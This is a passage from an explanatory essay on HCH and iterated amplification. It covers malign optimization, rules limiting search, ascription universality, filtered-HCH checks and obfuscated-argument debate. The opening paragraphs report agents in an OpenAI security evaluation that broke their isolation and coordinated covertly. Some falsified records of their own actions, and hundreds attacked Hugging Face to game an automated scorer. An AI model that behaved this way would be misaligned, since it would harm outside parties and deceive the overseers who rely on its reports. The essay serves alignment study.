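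A much larger group of agents acted together in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of them, supposedly isolated from one another, on computer-security tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR and a collaborator from Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, and they attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could pass anyway.

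The agents developed an organisation that OpenAI had not designed. METR estimates that one agent gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to this coordinator. The agents agreed on signals for claiming, vetoing and stopping work on shared tools. Some risked failing their own tasks to obtain information for the others. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent quickly joined the attack, although they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

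Some of their practices also spread in the way selection requires. Agents began their messages with the same two letters, which put the messages at the top of the list other agents saw. METR suggests that the agent that started the board may have taken the letters from an unrelated name it had seen. If so, an accidental variant became standard because it was easy to see. The agents also developed successively more sophisticated ways to falsify records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the agents in METR's sample used them.

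But each agent was already trying to get a passing score, and those with impossible tasks had a common interest in fooling the scorer, so the group's aim did not emerge from selection among messages. A closer parallel to malign optimization in HCH would be a group that pursued something none of its members was trying to achieve. The agents' coordination may also have been less impressive than it looks. They never found a general way to fool the scorer in the period METR studied, and METR could not tell how far working together had helped them. Because the records were so long, METR relied heavily on other AI agents to read them, and it warns that these agents may have exaggerated how well the group coordinated.

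The incident is weak evidence about HCH for other reasons too. Developers train agents like these partly by reinforcement, which rewards success at tasks and can teach a model to look for ways around a scorer. Hugh has had no such training. One researcher told METR that the agents had also learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from strangers. Unlike the members of a plain tree, the agents could also exchange messages with their peers on a board that kept everything, test their ideas, and report what worked.

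The incident is more relevant to whether a real system would remain a plain tree. By definition, the people in a plain HCH tree can communicate only through questions and answers, so selection lacks most of what it needs. OpenAI's agents were not supposed to communicate at all, but they built a lasting shared memory out of a system for installing software. Anyone who built an approximation to HCH out of AI models and relied on the separation between nodes for safety would have to enforce that separation against the nodes themselves.

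## Whether the people in the tree could do without open-ended search

Most of the dangers described so far begin when somebody in the tree asks for a search through all programs or all texts. That person means well and may know the arguments against such searches, so they could instead refuse to run programs that nobody understands, limit every search to a small and familiar set of possibilities, and accept a result only if it comes with reasons they can check. Iterated amplification trains a model to imitate these people, so their caution should carry over to the model. The usual objection is that a less careful system might find answers that the careful tree cannot.

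### A rulebook for searches

A doctoral student in philosophy who reviewed the problem proposed giving Hugh a rulebook before training begins. It would forbid any unrestricted search through computations. It would also tell him to reply that he can't safely answer questions about politics or decision theory, where he might meet arguments or threats that change his goals. Hugh doesn't have to foresee every danger, because he can rule out whole areas and accept losing some harmless questions. The student argues that ordinary human thought is fairly safe because people have produced few texts that turn a careful reader against their own goals, while computer searches have no such record.

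Somebody has to decide how wide a search may be, and one possible test is the length of the strings being searched. Choosing a subset of 20 projects means searching through strings of 20 bits, which are too short to encode sophisticated programs. Xu guessed that the shortest program that leads to intelligent life is about 16 bytes, or 128 bits. A limit of 40 bits would be well below that and still let the tree compare about a trillion candidates.

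Permitted searches can add up, though. Suppose one node finds the best 40-bit opening of a text and passes it to the next node, which looks for the best 40-bit continuation. After 25 searches, the tree has chosen a 1,000-bit text without anyone exceeding the limit. The tree examined far fewer than 2^1,000 texts, so it is less likely to find a rare harmful one, but it still selected at every step for whatever its judges liked. A stricter rule would count the bits along the whole chain. Each question would then have to carry a record of the searches behind it, which would also help people lower down, who otherwise can't tell what they are taking part in.

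Readers of the student's review described problems that the rulebook would miss. One reader expected most failures to come from patterns that human nature already reinforces and that recover from small departures. These patterns need no search, so a rule against searching won't stop them, although other changes to the tree might. Another reader said an enemy outside the tree could run the forbidden search and send in the result as an innocent-looking question. The student replied that he was picturing a time when no such enemy had both advanced AI and access to the tree.

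The third reader doubted that Hugh would always follow the rules. He might break one if he believed that doing so would prevent a catastrophe, and a model trained only on ordinary cases in which he obeyed could generalise to either obeying or breaking the rule in that situation.

### Giving each person less to read

Limiting what each node reads, as Christiano suggested for the search over advice, protects the readers directly. William Saunders reported in 2018 that Christiano thought messages of up to about six common English words were guaranteed to be safe. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, that allows 10^18 six-word messages, most of them nonsense. It would be hard to fit an argument that could change a thoughtful person's goals into six words.

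People would handle longer material through references. A person might receive the question "Will {the repair} stop {the leak}?", where each pair of braces stands for a large collection of further messages. That person can ask other people about the contents but never reads them all. Christiano imagined representing facts, models and even a user's values as big trees of short messages.

This restriction does not stop the tree from running a program one memory cell at a time, since six words can pick out one of roughly a billion cells at one of roughly a billion steps. The tree therefore needs a rule about which programs to run as well as the limit on reading.

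The team as a whole may still misbehave in what *Towards formalizing universality* calls "exotic corners of the input space". Suppose somebody gives the tree a 50-sentence report claiming that the dam has a crack. A different person reads each sentence and judges, reasonably, that it multiplies the odds of a crack by 1.2. The person above multiplies the 50 answers together and concludes that the report multiplies the odds by about 9,100. But every sentence describes the same ambiguous measurement in different words, so the whole report should have multiplied the odds by only 1.2. An instruction to look for repetition would fix this case, but a search for texts that impress the tree would then favour those that exploit any other flaws in the way it combines answers.

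Christiano hoped to remove such flaws gradually through security amplification. A group of helpers handles inputs more safely than one person would, a model learns to imitate the group, and the process repeats with the safer model. He suggested measuring progress by how hard it is to find an input that causes bad behaviour, since nobody will encounter one in practice if finding it is exponentially difficult. That difficulty gives less protection inside a tree, because a tree 100 levels deep in which everyone asks two questions can examine about 10^30 candidates. If one input in 10^20 were bad, people outside would probably never see one, but the tree would encounter about ten billion.

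Short messages also prevent Hugh from using some of his knowledge. Wei Dai gave the example of a translator who needs to read a whole sentence to understand it. If the tree splits the sentence into fragments, no node can use that skill. Dai worried that the same might be true of corrigibility. A person can tell that a request would take control away from the user only if they see enough of the request.

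### Keeping the user in control at every step

In a discussion with Dai, Christiano explained how careful people could introduce dangerous optimization by asking reasonable questions. A node asks, "What does the user want?" and gets back a description of the user's values, V. It then asks which behaviour is best according to V. The second question starts an optimization for V itself, in which the user has no further role. Christiano would instead have the node ask what it should do *given that V is its best guess* about the user's values.

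Suppose V gives a 60 per cent chance that the user wants dark toast and a 40 per cent chance that she wants it light. The right toast scores 10 points, the wrong toast scores 0, and asking her first takes off 1 point. Someone who treats V as a finished description of what is good makes dark toast and scores 6 on average. A person who remembers that V is a guess about this particular user would ask her instead and score 9. Dai had assumed that V would include uncertainty. Christiano answered that uncertainty was not enough, because the node also has to know that V is meant to describe *her* values before it can tell what would count as finding out more.

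He wanted the same care at every later step. People often plan by working backwards from a goal, which may lead them to a step such as making sure that a meddlesome human can't interfere. A corrigible planner notices that this step is bad and abandons the plan. For the same reason, people in the tree should ask their helpers for the fastest corrigible way to make the user some toast, rather than just the fastest way, or ask for a method and its pros and cons, which the helpers work out while they devise the method.

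This measure uses up more of the limited text each node can read, because stating a question's purpose and conditions makes the question longer. Nodes could instead refer to the purpose in braces, but then the protection would depend on whether the nodes receiving the question looked up the purpose and understood the part they read.

Christiano thought that a corrigible tree would probably have to be bigger to perform as well as one that wasn't corrigible. If each person asks twelve questions instead of ten, with the extra two about keeping the user in control, a tree with six levels below the top has about 3 million people in its bottom row instead of 1 million. With 100 levels, the bottom row is about 83 million times as large as it would be without the extra questions. But nobody will build the tree, and Christiano hoped that the only extra work for the trained model would be behaving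 corrigibly itself, which he expected to take little.

Christiano wasn't sure that people could carry out all of a tree's optimization without open-ended search, though it looked doable to him. He also said he did not know exactly what a person in the tree should do to be corrigible. Dai asked how an AI could count as unaligned if it only did what an aligned person would do with the same misunderstanding. Christiano replied, much as he had to Yudkowsky, that aligned people can carry out unaligned optimization. He hoped to prove that each round of amplification preserves alignment. If the proof failed, he might require a stronger property at each round or change how the helpers work together.

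### Letting people judge the hypotheses

A tree that searches for programs does so because there is more data than anybody can read. In 2020, Christiano proposed a way to learn from large amounts of data while leaving the choice of explanation to people. Barnes (2021) explains a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, using the example of labelled photographs in which every husky stands on snow. Some huskies in the new, unlabelled photographs are on grass. A neural network may have learned that a white lower half means "husky", since this rule works perfectly on the labelled photographs. A person would find the rule absurd even without knowing what a husky looks like.

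The procedure searches for a text z of instructions, such as a description of a husky as a large, fluffy dog that resembles a wolf. People judge how plausible z is, then use it to label the old photographs. The chosen text z* is the one with the highest value of

log prior(z) + the sum of log P(correct label | photograph, z) over all the old photographs,

where both probabilities are people's own judgements. Models learn to imitate these judgements so that the search doesn't need a person at every step. Finally, people use z* to label a sample of the new photographs, and another model learns to label the rest as they would.

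If two texts fit the old photographs equally well, people's sense of what is plausible decides between them. But a small difference in fit can outweigh that judgement. Suppose people consider the snow rule 1,000 times less plausible than the description of the dog, but the rule gives each correct label a probability of 99.9 per cent and the description gives it 99 per cent. Over 1,000 photographs, this difference favours the snow rule by a factor of about 8,500, so the procedure picks it.

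Christiano compared the person to the programming language in a universal prior, and z to the program. If z claimed in plain words that beings in another universe were copying the dam's readings, a person would give z very little weight, no matter how short it was. People also make the forecasts themselves, using z, so nobody has to run a program containing a civilization.

The procedure still searches for a text that people will rate highly. The text has to help them predict the past, so one that only persuades would fail, but one with good rules for ordinary winters and a single false statement about extreme floods could still succeed. Barnes suggests letting people propose texts and training a model to imitate how they explore, which is a narrower search than trying every string of letters.

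Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected that people are bad at judging the plausibility of even simple statements, and that he had no idea how to do it for a long text whose claims affect one another. Barnes replied that nobody has a better prior than a person with helpers, and that people would only need to say whether a change made the text more or less plausible. Ngo also asked why one shouldn't train a system to make predictions and explain them, and penalize explanations that sound fishy. Barnes answered that nothing in that scheme makes the explanation match the system's real reasoning, whereas z is scored on what people can predict with it.

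Some knowledge may also be hard to put into text. Barnes doubts that instructions about protein folding could be written in a form a person could use. An alternative is to let z be a neural network with notes on what each part detects. People would check whether the notes explain the network's connections. They would become suspicious if a part labelled "snow" could activate the part labelled "husky" without any sign of ears or a tail. It is not clear that notes could convey everything a network has learned. Christiano later expected that z would have to look much like a network's weights. He said that the problem seemed really hard and was perhaps only a restatement of the original one. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later technical review, strongly criticises the idea but tries to leave some room for optimism.

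The models that imitate people could also go wrong. A commenter on Christiano's proposal imagined a model that is trained on N human answers, then used to produce 10N more, with a 1 in 10N chance that any given answer is catastrophic. The model would have about a 90 per cent chance of getting through training without a catastrophe, then about a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one in use. Christiano agreed that his method guarantees only good average behaviour and that rare failures need a separate remedy.

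### What a careful tree might be unable to reach

Christiano uses the term "obstruction" for a limit that no number of helpers can overcome. *Capability amplification* defines a policy as a complete way of responding to inputs. An obstruction divides all the policies a system could learn into two groups, where no amount of amplification makes a policy in the lower group as good as any policy in the upper group. A process that starts in the lower group will stay there through any number of rounds.

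His example is a person whose brain contains a random function. You give the person a string of bits, one per second, and they reply with a 0 or a 1. The replies follow no pattern, so the only way to learn one is to give the person the whole string. If every helper has only 60 seconds, the helpers together can report the reply to any string of up to 60 bits, but even a million of them can't work out the reply to one 61-bit string. Hugh's skill as a translator might be like this if he can read only six words at a time.

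How much an obstruction matters depends on what information it keeps the system from getting. Missing random bits would do no harm. Missing facts about human values might be tolerable, because a system can avoid obvious disasters and keep people in control while it learns the rest. Christiano thought the worst case was missing information about how to predict or act effectively, since a rival that had this information could outcompete the system.

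Requiring reasons may create an obstruction of this worst kind. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano does not expect every good way of reasoning to have a clear argument in its favour. Where an argument exists, it may be much harder to find than the method, and a version people can follow may be much longer than the method. He is fairly optimistic about systems that design other systems for reasons they could explain, but "much more worried" about opaque computations that "just work".

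The 2019 forum post *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* gives a human example. Somebody asked the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan to find a house on a street numbered from 1 to n, with n between 50 and 500, such that the house numbers to its left and to its right have the same total. A tree could settle this with 451 people who each try one value of n. The person who tried 288 would find that house 204 works, with a total of 20,706 on each side. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on) that gave the answer for streets of every length. He said he had known at once that the answer was a continued fraction, and that when he asked himself which one, the answer came to him.

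*Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* accepts that people can check results like Ramanujan's by breaking them into steps, as mathematicians have done for most of the nearly 3,900 he compiled, but doubts that people who reason in explicit steps could have produced them. A search could produce such results for the tree to check, but the rulebook restricts searches. One reader of the post replied that Ramanujan's thinking was probably not so different from that of other brilliant mathematicians, and that a system able to imitate today's best could imitate him too. Each node keeps its own intuition, so a tree of Ramanujans would have plenty of insight about any question that fits into one message. The difficulty is with insights that require more reading than one person can do, or a kind of thinking that no human has.

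Another reader suggested that the tree could treat every computation it fails to understand within a fixed budget as a problem, and use only the rest. This strictest version of the careful policy is safe as long as the tree is right about what it understands, but it rules out every method that works for reasons the tree can't find within the budget.

### Finding a drug both ways

Suppose someone asks the tree for a drug that blocks a protein in a dangerous bacterium. Each candidate molecule has five positions, each of which can hold any of 100 chemical groups, so there are ten billion candidates. Ten of them work. Chemists have the results of 10,000 earlier tests, and the laboratory has time for 100 more.

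In the careful tree, people write a formula that scores each molecule by how well its shape and charges fit the protein. Any chemist could explain each part of the formula. They apply it to all ten billion molecules. This search is large, but it can return only a molecule. The formula passes half of the molecules that work and one in a million of those that don't. In the other tree, people search through all programs for the one that best predicts the 10,000 earlier results, and use that program in place of the formula. The program also passes half of the molecules that work, but only one in a billion of those that don't.

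| | Formula that people understand | Program found by search |
|---|---|---|
| Working molecules passed | About 5 | About 5 |
| Useless molecules passed | About 10,000 | About 10 |
| Chance that 100 laboratory tests find a drug | About 5% | Nearly 100% |

The figures are invented, but they show what the careful tree gives up. It could find the same five drugs by testing all 10,005 molecules that passed, about 670 times as many as the other tree needs to test. That might be feasible if tests require few resources. Imitative generalisation could narrow the gap by finding better rules that chemists consider plausible, if someone can put the relevant chemistry into words.

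The program found by search may be a malign optimizer. If so, of the molecules that work, it could list only the one that damages the liver after several years, and a short laboratory test would miss the damage. It could do little else as long as the tree uses only its list of molecules. It can't address anybody or propose a plan, and only ten molecules work, so the laboratory would reject any others it listed. Longer safety trials would reduce the danger further.

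These protections depend on the task. If someone asked the tree how a government should respond to an epidemic, the answer would be text that could recommend anything, and no laboratory could test it first. A search through programs might improve that answer as much as it improved the drug search, but the people in the tree would have to trust its result.

### How much capability the tree can give up

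The drug example suggests that people can separate useful search from dangerous search when the range of possible answers is narrow and something outside the tree can test them. The dispute is mainly about other cases. Christiano thought that to compete in those cases, a system would need to be able to search over many actions for the most highly rated one, which he called a pretty good algorithm. Amplification also strengthens whatever optimizing the people in the tree do themselves. He therefore wanted to fix the weaknesses that a search exploits, and thought that limiting the search would be tricky but might help.

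One such limit is quantilizing, in which the system picks at random from, say, the best 1 per cent of ordinary proposals. This makes a bad proposal at most 100 times as likely as it is among ordinary proposals. If one in a billion proposals from careful people would be disastrous, the system chooses a disastrous one at most one time in ten million. But it never seeks out the best plan, so a rival that does will have an advantage.

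Whether that advantage is decisive depends on what the tree is for. The philosophy student wanted it to help researchers design a better AI system, after which they could retire it. A slow tree that refuses many questions might be good enough for that purpose if its builders have a head start over less careful groups, though he acknowledged that the extra computation would shorten the head start. One of his readers objected that a tree that avoids politics can't help moral and social progress keep up with technology, and that a hostile AI could confront the tree's users with the questions about threats and bargaining that the rulebook excludes.

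Christiano also believed that a tree needs to be competitive to stay safe. He wrote that HCH has to be capable enough to remain "stable/aligned against internal optimization pressure". If part of the tree begins to optimize for its own goal despite the rules, the rest will have to recognise what it is doing. People who have given up the strongest methods of reasoning may be less able to do so.

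## Whether the tree could know what its subcomputations know, and what checking costs

The people in a tree could run dangerous searches, rather than avoid them, and make sure that the tree knows at least as much as anything inside it. A program that plans to mislead the tree contains information about the plan, and a tree with the same information would anticipate the deception. Taylor's example in *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* suggests this defence, because its simulated aliens could do harm only by knowing something that the agent running them did not. Christiano tried to define this property in *Towards formalizing universality*, calling it ascription universality, but he considered the definition preliminary.

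### What a program believes

Christiano finds out what the tree believes by asking it. If it answers that there are "probably" infinitely many twin primes, he takes that as its belief. Asking won't work for a program that lies or can't answer questions, so he allows other methods. One is to assume that a chess program is trying to win and work out what it must believe for its moves to make sense. Another applies to a program that outputs 1 when given 113,327, which is prime. If it would have output 0 had the number been composite, one can say that it knows the number is prime. Christiano is unsure whether anyone can make this last method precise, because it depends on what would have happened if a mathematical truth had been false.

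The same methods apply to parts of a program. If one part arranges data in memory, the arrangement may reveal that part's beliefs about how the rest of the program will use the data. This matters because a malign optimizer may be a small part of a much larger computation.

Different methods of ascribing beliefs to a subcomputation can give different answers, and Christiano doesn't choose between them. The tree has to match the beliefs that any reasonable method would ascribe to its subcomputations. A method is reasonable, roughly, if it doesn't do the hard work itself. A program that prints "yes" in reply to every question will print "yes" when asked whether Fermat's last theorem is true, but it would be unreasonable to conclude that the program knows the theorem.

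One reader asked whether a program that converts images from GIF to JPEG believes that JPEG is the better format. Christiano replied that people may ascribe any fixed beliefs they like to a program, even beliefs about what will please God, because these don't make the tree's job harder. The tree has trouble only with beliefs that are accurate because the program did real work. Another reader objected that nobody can infer an imperfect reasoner's beliefs from its behaviour without assuming what kinds of mistakes it makes. Christiano's approach avoids part of this problem because it doesn't require choosing the one correct method for inferring beliefs. It still requires specifying which methods are reasonable, which he calls the biggest source of informality in the definition.

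### When one set of beliefs dominates another

No tree could estimate every quantity more accurately than a program does, because even true information sometimes makes an estimate worse. So this can't be the standard for calling the tree better informed. Suppose somebody rolls a die and gets a 2. Before you hear anything, you give a probability of 1/2 to a roll above 3. If you then learn that the roll was even, you should raise this to 2/3, which is further from the truth.

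Christiano instead compares the two sets of beliefs from the viewpoint of an observer. Let E be the observer's expectations, E1 the tree's and E2 the program's. E[X] is the observer's estimate of a quantity X. If X is 1 when some statement is true and 0 when it is false, E[X] is the probability that the observer gives to the statement. The tree's beliefs dominate the program's if, for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ,

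E[X | Φ(E1, E2)] = E[ E1[X] | Φ(E1, E2) ]

The vertical bar means "given that", and Φ is a fact about the two sets of beliefs, such as "the tree's estimate is 2 per cent and the program's is 95 per cent". The left side is the observer's estimate of X after learning Φ. The right side is what the observer, also knowing Φ, expects the tree's estimate to be. When the two sides are always equal, the observer defers to the tree, and the program's beliefs give no reason to do otherwise. Christiano calls Φ "nice", roughly, if it is simple to define and, whenever it holds, can be confirmed by checking finitely many beliefs to a limited precision.

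Suppose a program has designed 1,000 computers and put a backdoor in 100 of them. The tree can't tell which ones, so it gives each design a 10 per cent chance of having a backdoor. These estimates are right on average, and an observer who knew only the tree's answers could not improve on them. But the program believes that exactly those 100 designs have backdoors. Let Φ be "the program believes that this design has a backdoor". The left side of the equation is 100 per cent and the right side is 10 per cent, so the tree doesn't dominate the program. To dominate it, the tree would have to pick out the same 100 designs.

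The equation would hold if the tree believed whatever the observer would believe after seeing evidence that included everything in E1 and E2. It would then follow from the standard rule of probability that a person's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates they expect to have after learning more. Dominance therefore captures the idea that the tree has taken in everything useful in the program's beliefs.

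Whether an observer can reasonably trust a computation's beliefs depends on how they came about. Two computations might produce identical numbers, one by doing a lot of work and the other because its author wrote the numbers in. An observer could reasonably trust only the first, even if the author guessed correctly.

No single tree can dominate every program, since some larger program will always know more. Christiano therefore considers a family of trees, A[C], in which the tree grows with the program C that it has to dominate. The family is universal if A[C] dominates C for every C. In the idealized version, the tree depends only on how complex C is. In the practical version, it can also inspect C, for example by reading a record of C's run.

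Christiano wants A[C] to be only slightly more powerful than C. He compares this to a universal Turing machine, which can run any other Turing machine with a modest slowdown. He hoped, for example, that max-HCH with a budget of kn dominates max-HCH with a budget of n for some constant k greater than 1. He did not prove this or a similar result for plain HCH.

### Tricks, luck and selection

If the tree dominates a program that proposes a computer with a backdoor that will work, the tree will know about the backdoor. Wei Dai asked whether "expecting" the tree to cope just meant giving it better than even odds. Christiano replied that he meant something much stronger: if the tree can't tell that the program is trying to cause harm, then learning that it is should give an observer no evidence that anything bad will happen.

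A program can still succeed by luck, since it might rely on an assumption that the tree considers silly but that turns out to be true. Suppose that one program in a million would mislead the tree in this way. Someone who runs a single program is unlikely to get one of these, but a search through a billion programs will include about 1,000 of them, and may pick one because the tree's judges rate it so highly. Christiano therefore lets C be the whole process, as with the search for advice, so the tree has to know what the search has in effect discovered, such as that the judges overlook a certain kind of flaw.

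Hubinger gave another reason to include the process that produces a program. Training might turn a search for ways to betray the user into something like a table of ready-made responses. The beliefs were in the training, and nobody would ascribe any to the table, so a tree could dominate the table without noticing anything wrong.

A dormant program raises a similar problem. It might behave well until somebody factors RSA-2048, a published 617-digit product of two large primes, and only then act against its users. Until then, it may contain no plan for the tree to know about. Christiano suggested looking for such triggers by describing situations without producing them. A tester can ask what the program would do "if it saw that somebody had factored RSA-2048" without having the factors. In an HCH tree, one could also check the program each time it runs, including when it acts against its users,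 but the check would have to work at that moment.

### Four kinds of program

Christiano tried the definition on four kinds of reasoning that a tree might have to match. In three of them, C looks for a program f that correctly answers a set of past questions, then uses f to answer new ones.

The easiest case is deduction, where f draws conclusions from facts and axioms. One of his sample axioms is that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. Suppose we know whether Bob was bluffing in 100 past hands of poker, and f was right about 80 of them. If the axiom is true, f should be right 80 per cent of the time, but if it is false, f should do no better than chance. The record is about 235 million times as likely if the axiom is true as if it is false. Even a tree that had given the axiom one chance in a million would end up more than 99 per cent sure of it, and could then draw the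 same conclusions as f.

In the modelling case, f simulates a physical situation and reads off the result. The tree can test the simulation's laws of physics against past data in the same way. Suppose f simulates every atom in a room where Alice and Bob are talking. One could reasonably say that f has many beliefs about what Alice wants and what Bob will say next, but the tree would have to extract these from the positions of atoms. Christiano suggests that it search for "bridging" hypotheses, which link arrangements of atoms to facts about people, and keep those that explain what it already knows about the people. He hopes this is not much harder than finding the physics, because f's physics already had to account for many of the same facts.

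The manipulators in the universal prior pose a harder version of the Alice and Bob problem. A tree that examined their program would have to recognise inhabitants and plans in the cells of an unfamiliar universe. It knows a lot about people, which would help it check a bridging hypothesis about Alice, but all it knows about these inhabitants is that they copy sensor readings. The search for bridging hypotheses is also open-ended and might return something malign, so the tree would have to keep up with that too.

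Christiano calls his next case alien reasoning. Here f forecasts whether the stock market will rise by filling in a square table of numbers. Each row and each column stands for an uncertain statement, and each entry is supposed to be the probability that both statements are true. The entries must obey rules that real probabilities obey. Suppose that rising interest rates and falling profits together imply a recession. If the entry for "rates rise" and "profits fall" is 0.2, the entry for "rates rise" and "recession" must be at least 0.2. Of the tables that obey these rules, f picks the one with the largest determinant (a number calculated from all the entries) and reads off the entry for the market.

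Nobody tells the tree what the rows mean. It can easily learn that f's forecasts are good, but to dominate f it must also recover f's beliefs about interest rates and profits. If it tries reading the rows as statements about the economy, it could conclude either that f's procedure happens to give good forecasts under that reading, or that the economy really is the kind of thing that tables with large determinants describe. The second conclusion explains both why the table obeys the rules and why the forecasts are good, so Christiano hopes that it will often be the simpler explanation and that the tree will come to believe it when it is true. He calls this discussion pretty speculative and says he has no formal account of Bayesian reasoning that applies to it.

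*Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* discusses a similar case, an automated theorem-prover that reasons as Ramanujan did. According to the post, a universal HCH should be able to dominate such a prover. Besides checking each theorem, the tree would have to know whatever the prover's intuitions implied about theorems it had not yet stated.

The last case is self-improvement, where f designs a new program g that may have no record of success. People trust such programs because of their design. For example, someone who writes an automated mathematician and has a proof checker examine its output expects the program to be correct, and tests it mainly to catch slips. If the tree dominates f, it knows why f expects g to work and can use that to understand g. The same step then applies to any program that g designs.

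Christiano found this case less worrying than opaque computations that "just work". A search for programs that predict well selects them only because they work, so he was least confident about the kind of search that might give the tree a malign program.

### Whose viewpoint counts

Dominance depends on the observer, and Dai asked about quantities that only the observer knows. Suppose the observer has just picked a number from 1 to 10 and it is 7. The tree's best estimate is 5.5. The observer's estimate stays at 7, so the equation fails and the tree doesn't dominate anything. Christiano accepts this consequence. He writes that, from his own viewpoint, a debate he judges may be universal, but one Alice judges cannot be unless she knows everything he knows.

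Dai suggested a weaker condition:

E[X | E1[X]] = E[X | E1[X], Φ(E1, E2)]

Under this condition, the observer need not adopt the tree's estimate. But once the observer has heard it, learning more about the beliefs of the tree and the program should not change the observer's own estimate. Christiano answered with a counterexample. Suppose two sealed envelopes contain 10 and 90 pounds, and X is the amount in the one the observer has secretly chosen. The tree knows both amounts but not the choice, so it estimates 50. If the observer then learns that the tree believes that particular envelope contains 90 pounds, the observer's estimate of X becomes 90. The estimate has changed even though the tree already knew everything in the program, so Dai's condition fails as well.

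The viewpoint causes more trouble when the people in the tree can read only short messages, a limit Christiano suggested to protect them from manipulation. They cannot use any know-how that applies only to whole pages, so someone who still has that know-how will not regard the tree as universal. One could judge the tree from a poorer viewpoint that lacks the same knowledge, but Dai thought people should by default distrust any viewpoint poorer than their own.

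Christiano replied that you should be pretty happy if somebody convinced you that a person who knew little chemistry would expect an AI to turn out well. The AI might still cause a disaster that any chemist could have predicted, but overall you should expect to be safe. He thought the problem came from a flaw in the definition, which he expected to change before anybody relied on it. His reply is more reassuring about accidents than about optimizers. An accident would involve chemistry only by bad luck, but a search for something that gets past the tree could end up exploiting whatever the less informed viewpoint leaves out.

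### A tree that checks its own work

Christiano's January 2019 post *Universality and consequentialism within HCH* applied universality to malign optimizers inside HCH. It proposed filtered-HCH, in which a person answers a question with the help of further copies of filtered-HCH. Before anyone sees the answer, a procedure called Filter checks the transcript, which records all the questions, sub-questions and answers behind it. Filter queries filtered-HCH for the best argument that the transcript is problematic, then queries it again for whether the transcript should be treated as problematic in light of that argument. It does this three times and takes a majority vote. If the majority judges the transcript problematic, the user gets a symbol meaning "no answer".

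The proposal relies on the same reasoning as the backdoor example. A malign subcomputation that is trying to break the tree "knows" why its attempt might work. If filtered-HCH dominates every computation smaller versions of HCH can carry out, then filtered-HCH will know this too and withhold the answer. People answering questions usually trust their helpers, but those working for Filter treat the transcript as untrusted.

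It would be easy to check the people who inspected the dam and gradually learned to write alarming warnings, because the transcript would include their drafts and the notes recommending whichever draft frightened a helper most. Checking would be much harder if the tree had used the halving method to run a program found by search. The transcript would then be a long list of correct steps, and Filter would have to work out what the program was optimizing for. The proposal depends on universality to do this.

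*Universality and the "Filter"* (2021), written under Hubinger's mentorship, presents the filter as a way to analyse the risks of a powerful AI system's outputs. In its parable, a trusted team that improves social welfare finds one day that its measures favour turning everyone's skin blue. A human council finds a plausible explanation and approves the plan, with terrible results. A filter with access to health records and to what people have written about their bodies would have flagged the plan. One reader asked how this was better than telling the human overseers to be conservative, and whether it wouldn't be very expensive. The parable shows why a check should draw on more information than the team it checks. But the team proposes its plan openly, so the parable doesn't address how a filter would detect a hidden aim.

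The vote among three checks helps if failures are rare and independent. Suppose that a tree of a certain size turns malign one time in a million, that the risk rises in proportion to size, and that each check needs a tree ten times as large as the one it checks. Each check fails one time in 100,000, and at least two of the three fail about three times in ten billion. If the checks need trees 1,000 times as large, each fails one time in 1,000, and at least two fail about three times in a million, which is worse than the original risk. So the method works only if the tree can dominate a computation without being far larger than it.

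The assumption that the three checks fail independently is also a strong one. An input that makes people in the tree fail nearly every time may make all three checks fail too. Christiano hopes that a malign process running on top of well-meaning people would occupy only part of the tree, and that an instance of filtered-HCH too small to run the process could still detect it. Shah, who summarised the argument, found this part particularly hard to follow.

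A universal tree could also deal with malign predictors without examining them. The manipulators' program in the dam example gains influence because it predicts the readings well. In related work from the same period, Christiano suggested asking HCH for a prior over models of the world. If the tree knows what the manipulators know, its own predictions should be at least as good as theirs, and consulting their program would add little. The tree would still have to extract what they know from the program or find it out independently.

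### Errors that nobody can locate

Filter starts by asking for the best argument that something is wrong, but there may be no such argument that anyone can find. Barnes and Christiano described this difficulty in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020), while studying debates between AI systems in front of a judge. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into many steps that each look plausible. At least one step is wrong, but neither debater knows which.

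Factoring gives a simple example. Let N be a 600-digit product of two secret primes of similar size. A debater claims that N has no factor between 1 and its square root. He divides this interval into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. His opponent can quickly test that N is not prime, so she knows that one of the ten claims is false. To find out which one, she would have to start factoring N, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time for such numbers. If she challenges the wrong range, the debater defends a true statement and wins. Otherwise, he divides the range into ten again, and this continues for about 300 rounds until a single number is left. She has almost no chance of guessing correctly every time.

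The judge in this example could run the quick test. In harder cases, the opponent may have good reason to doubt the conclusion but nothing a judge can check. An idealized HCH tree with 300 levels could try every possible factor, so obfuscated arguments don't threaten it in the same way. They do threaten models that use limited computing power to imitate a tree. They also threaten the kind of checker Christiano wanted universality to provide, which has only slightly more computing power than the computation it is checking.

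Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras offered a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). In their protocol, a prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives each a probability instead of having to name the false one. The prover then picks an estimate to dispute and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that smaller claim until it reaches a claim the judge can settle.

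In the factoring example, the estimator can give each range a 90 per cent chance of containing no factor. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so he can't reliably pick out an estimate that is wrong in a given direction. Ten claims at 90 per cent give little support to the conclusion that all ten are true. Even if the claims were independent, that would happen only about 35 per cent of the time.

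Brown-Cohen and his co-authors prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as the opponent if the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion much. A chain of 100 necessary, independent steps is unstable. If the estimator lowers the probability of each step from 100 to 99 per cent, the probability of the conclusion falls to 37 per cent. The same error hardly affects the conclusion of an argument from 100 independent observations, any 60 of which would be enough.

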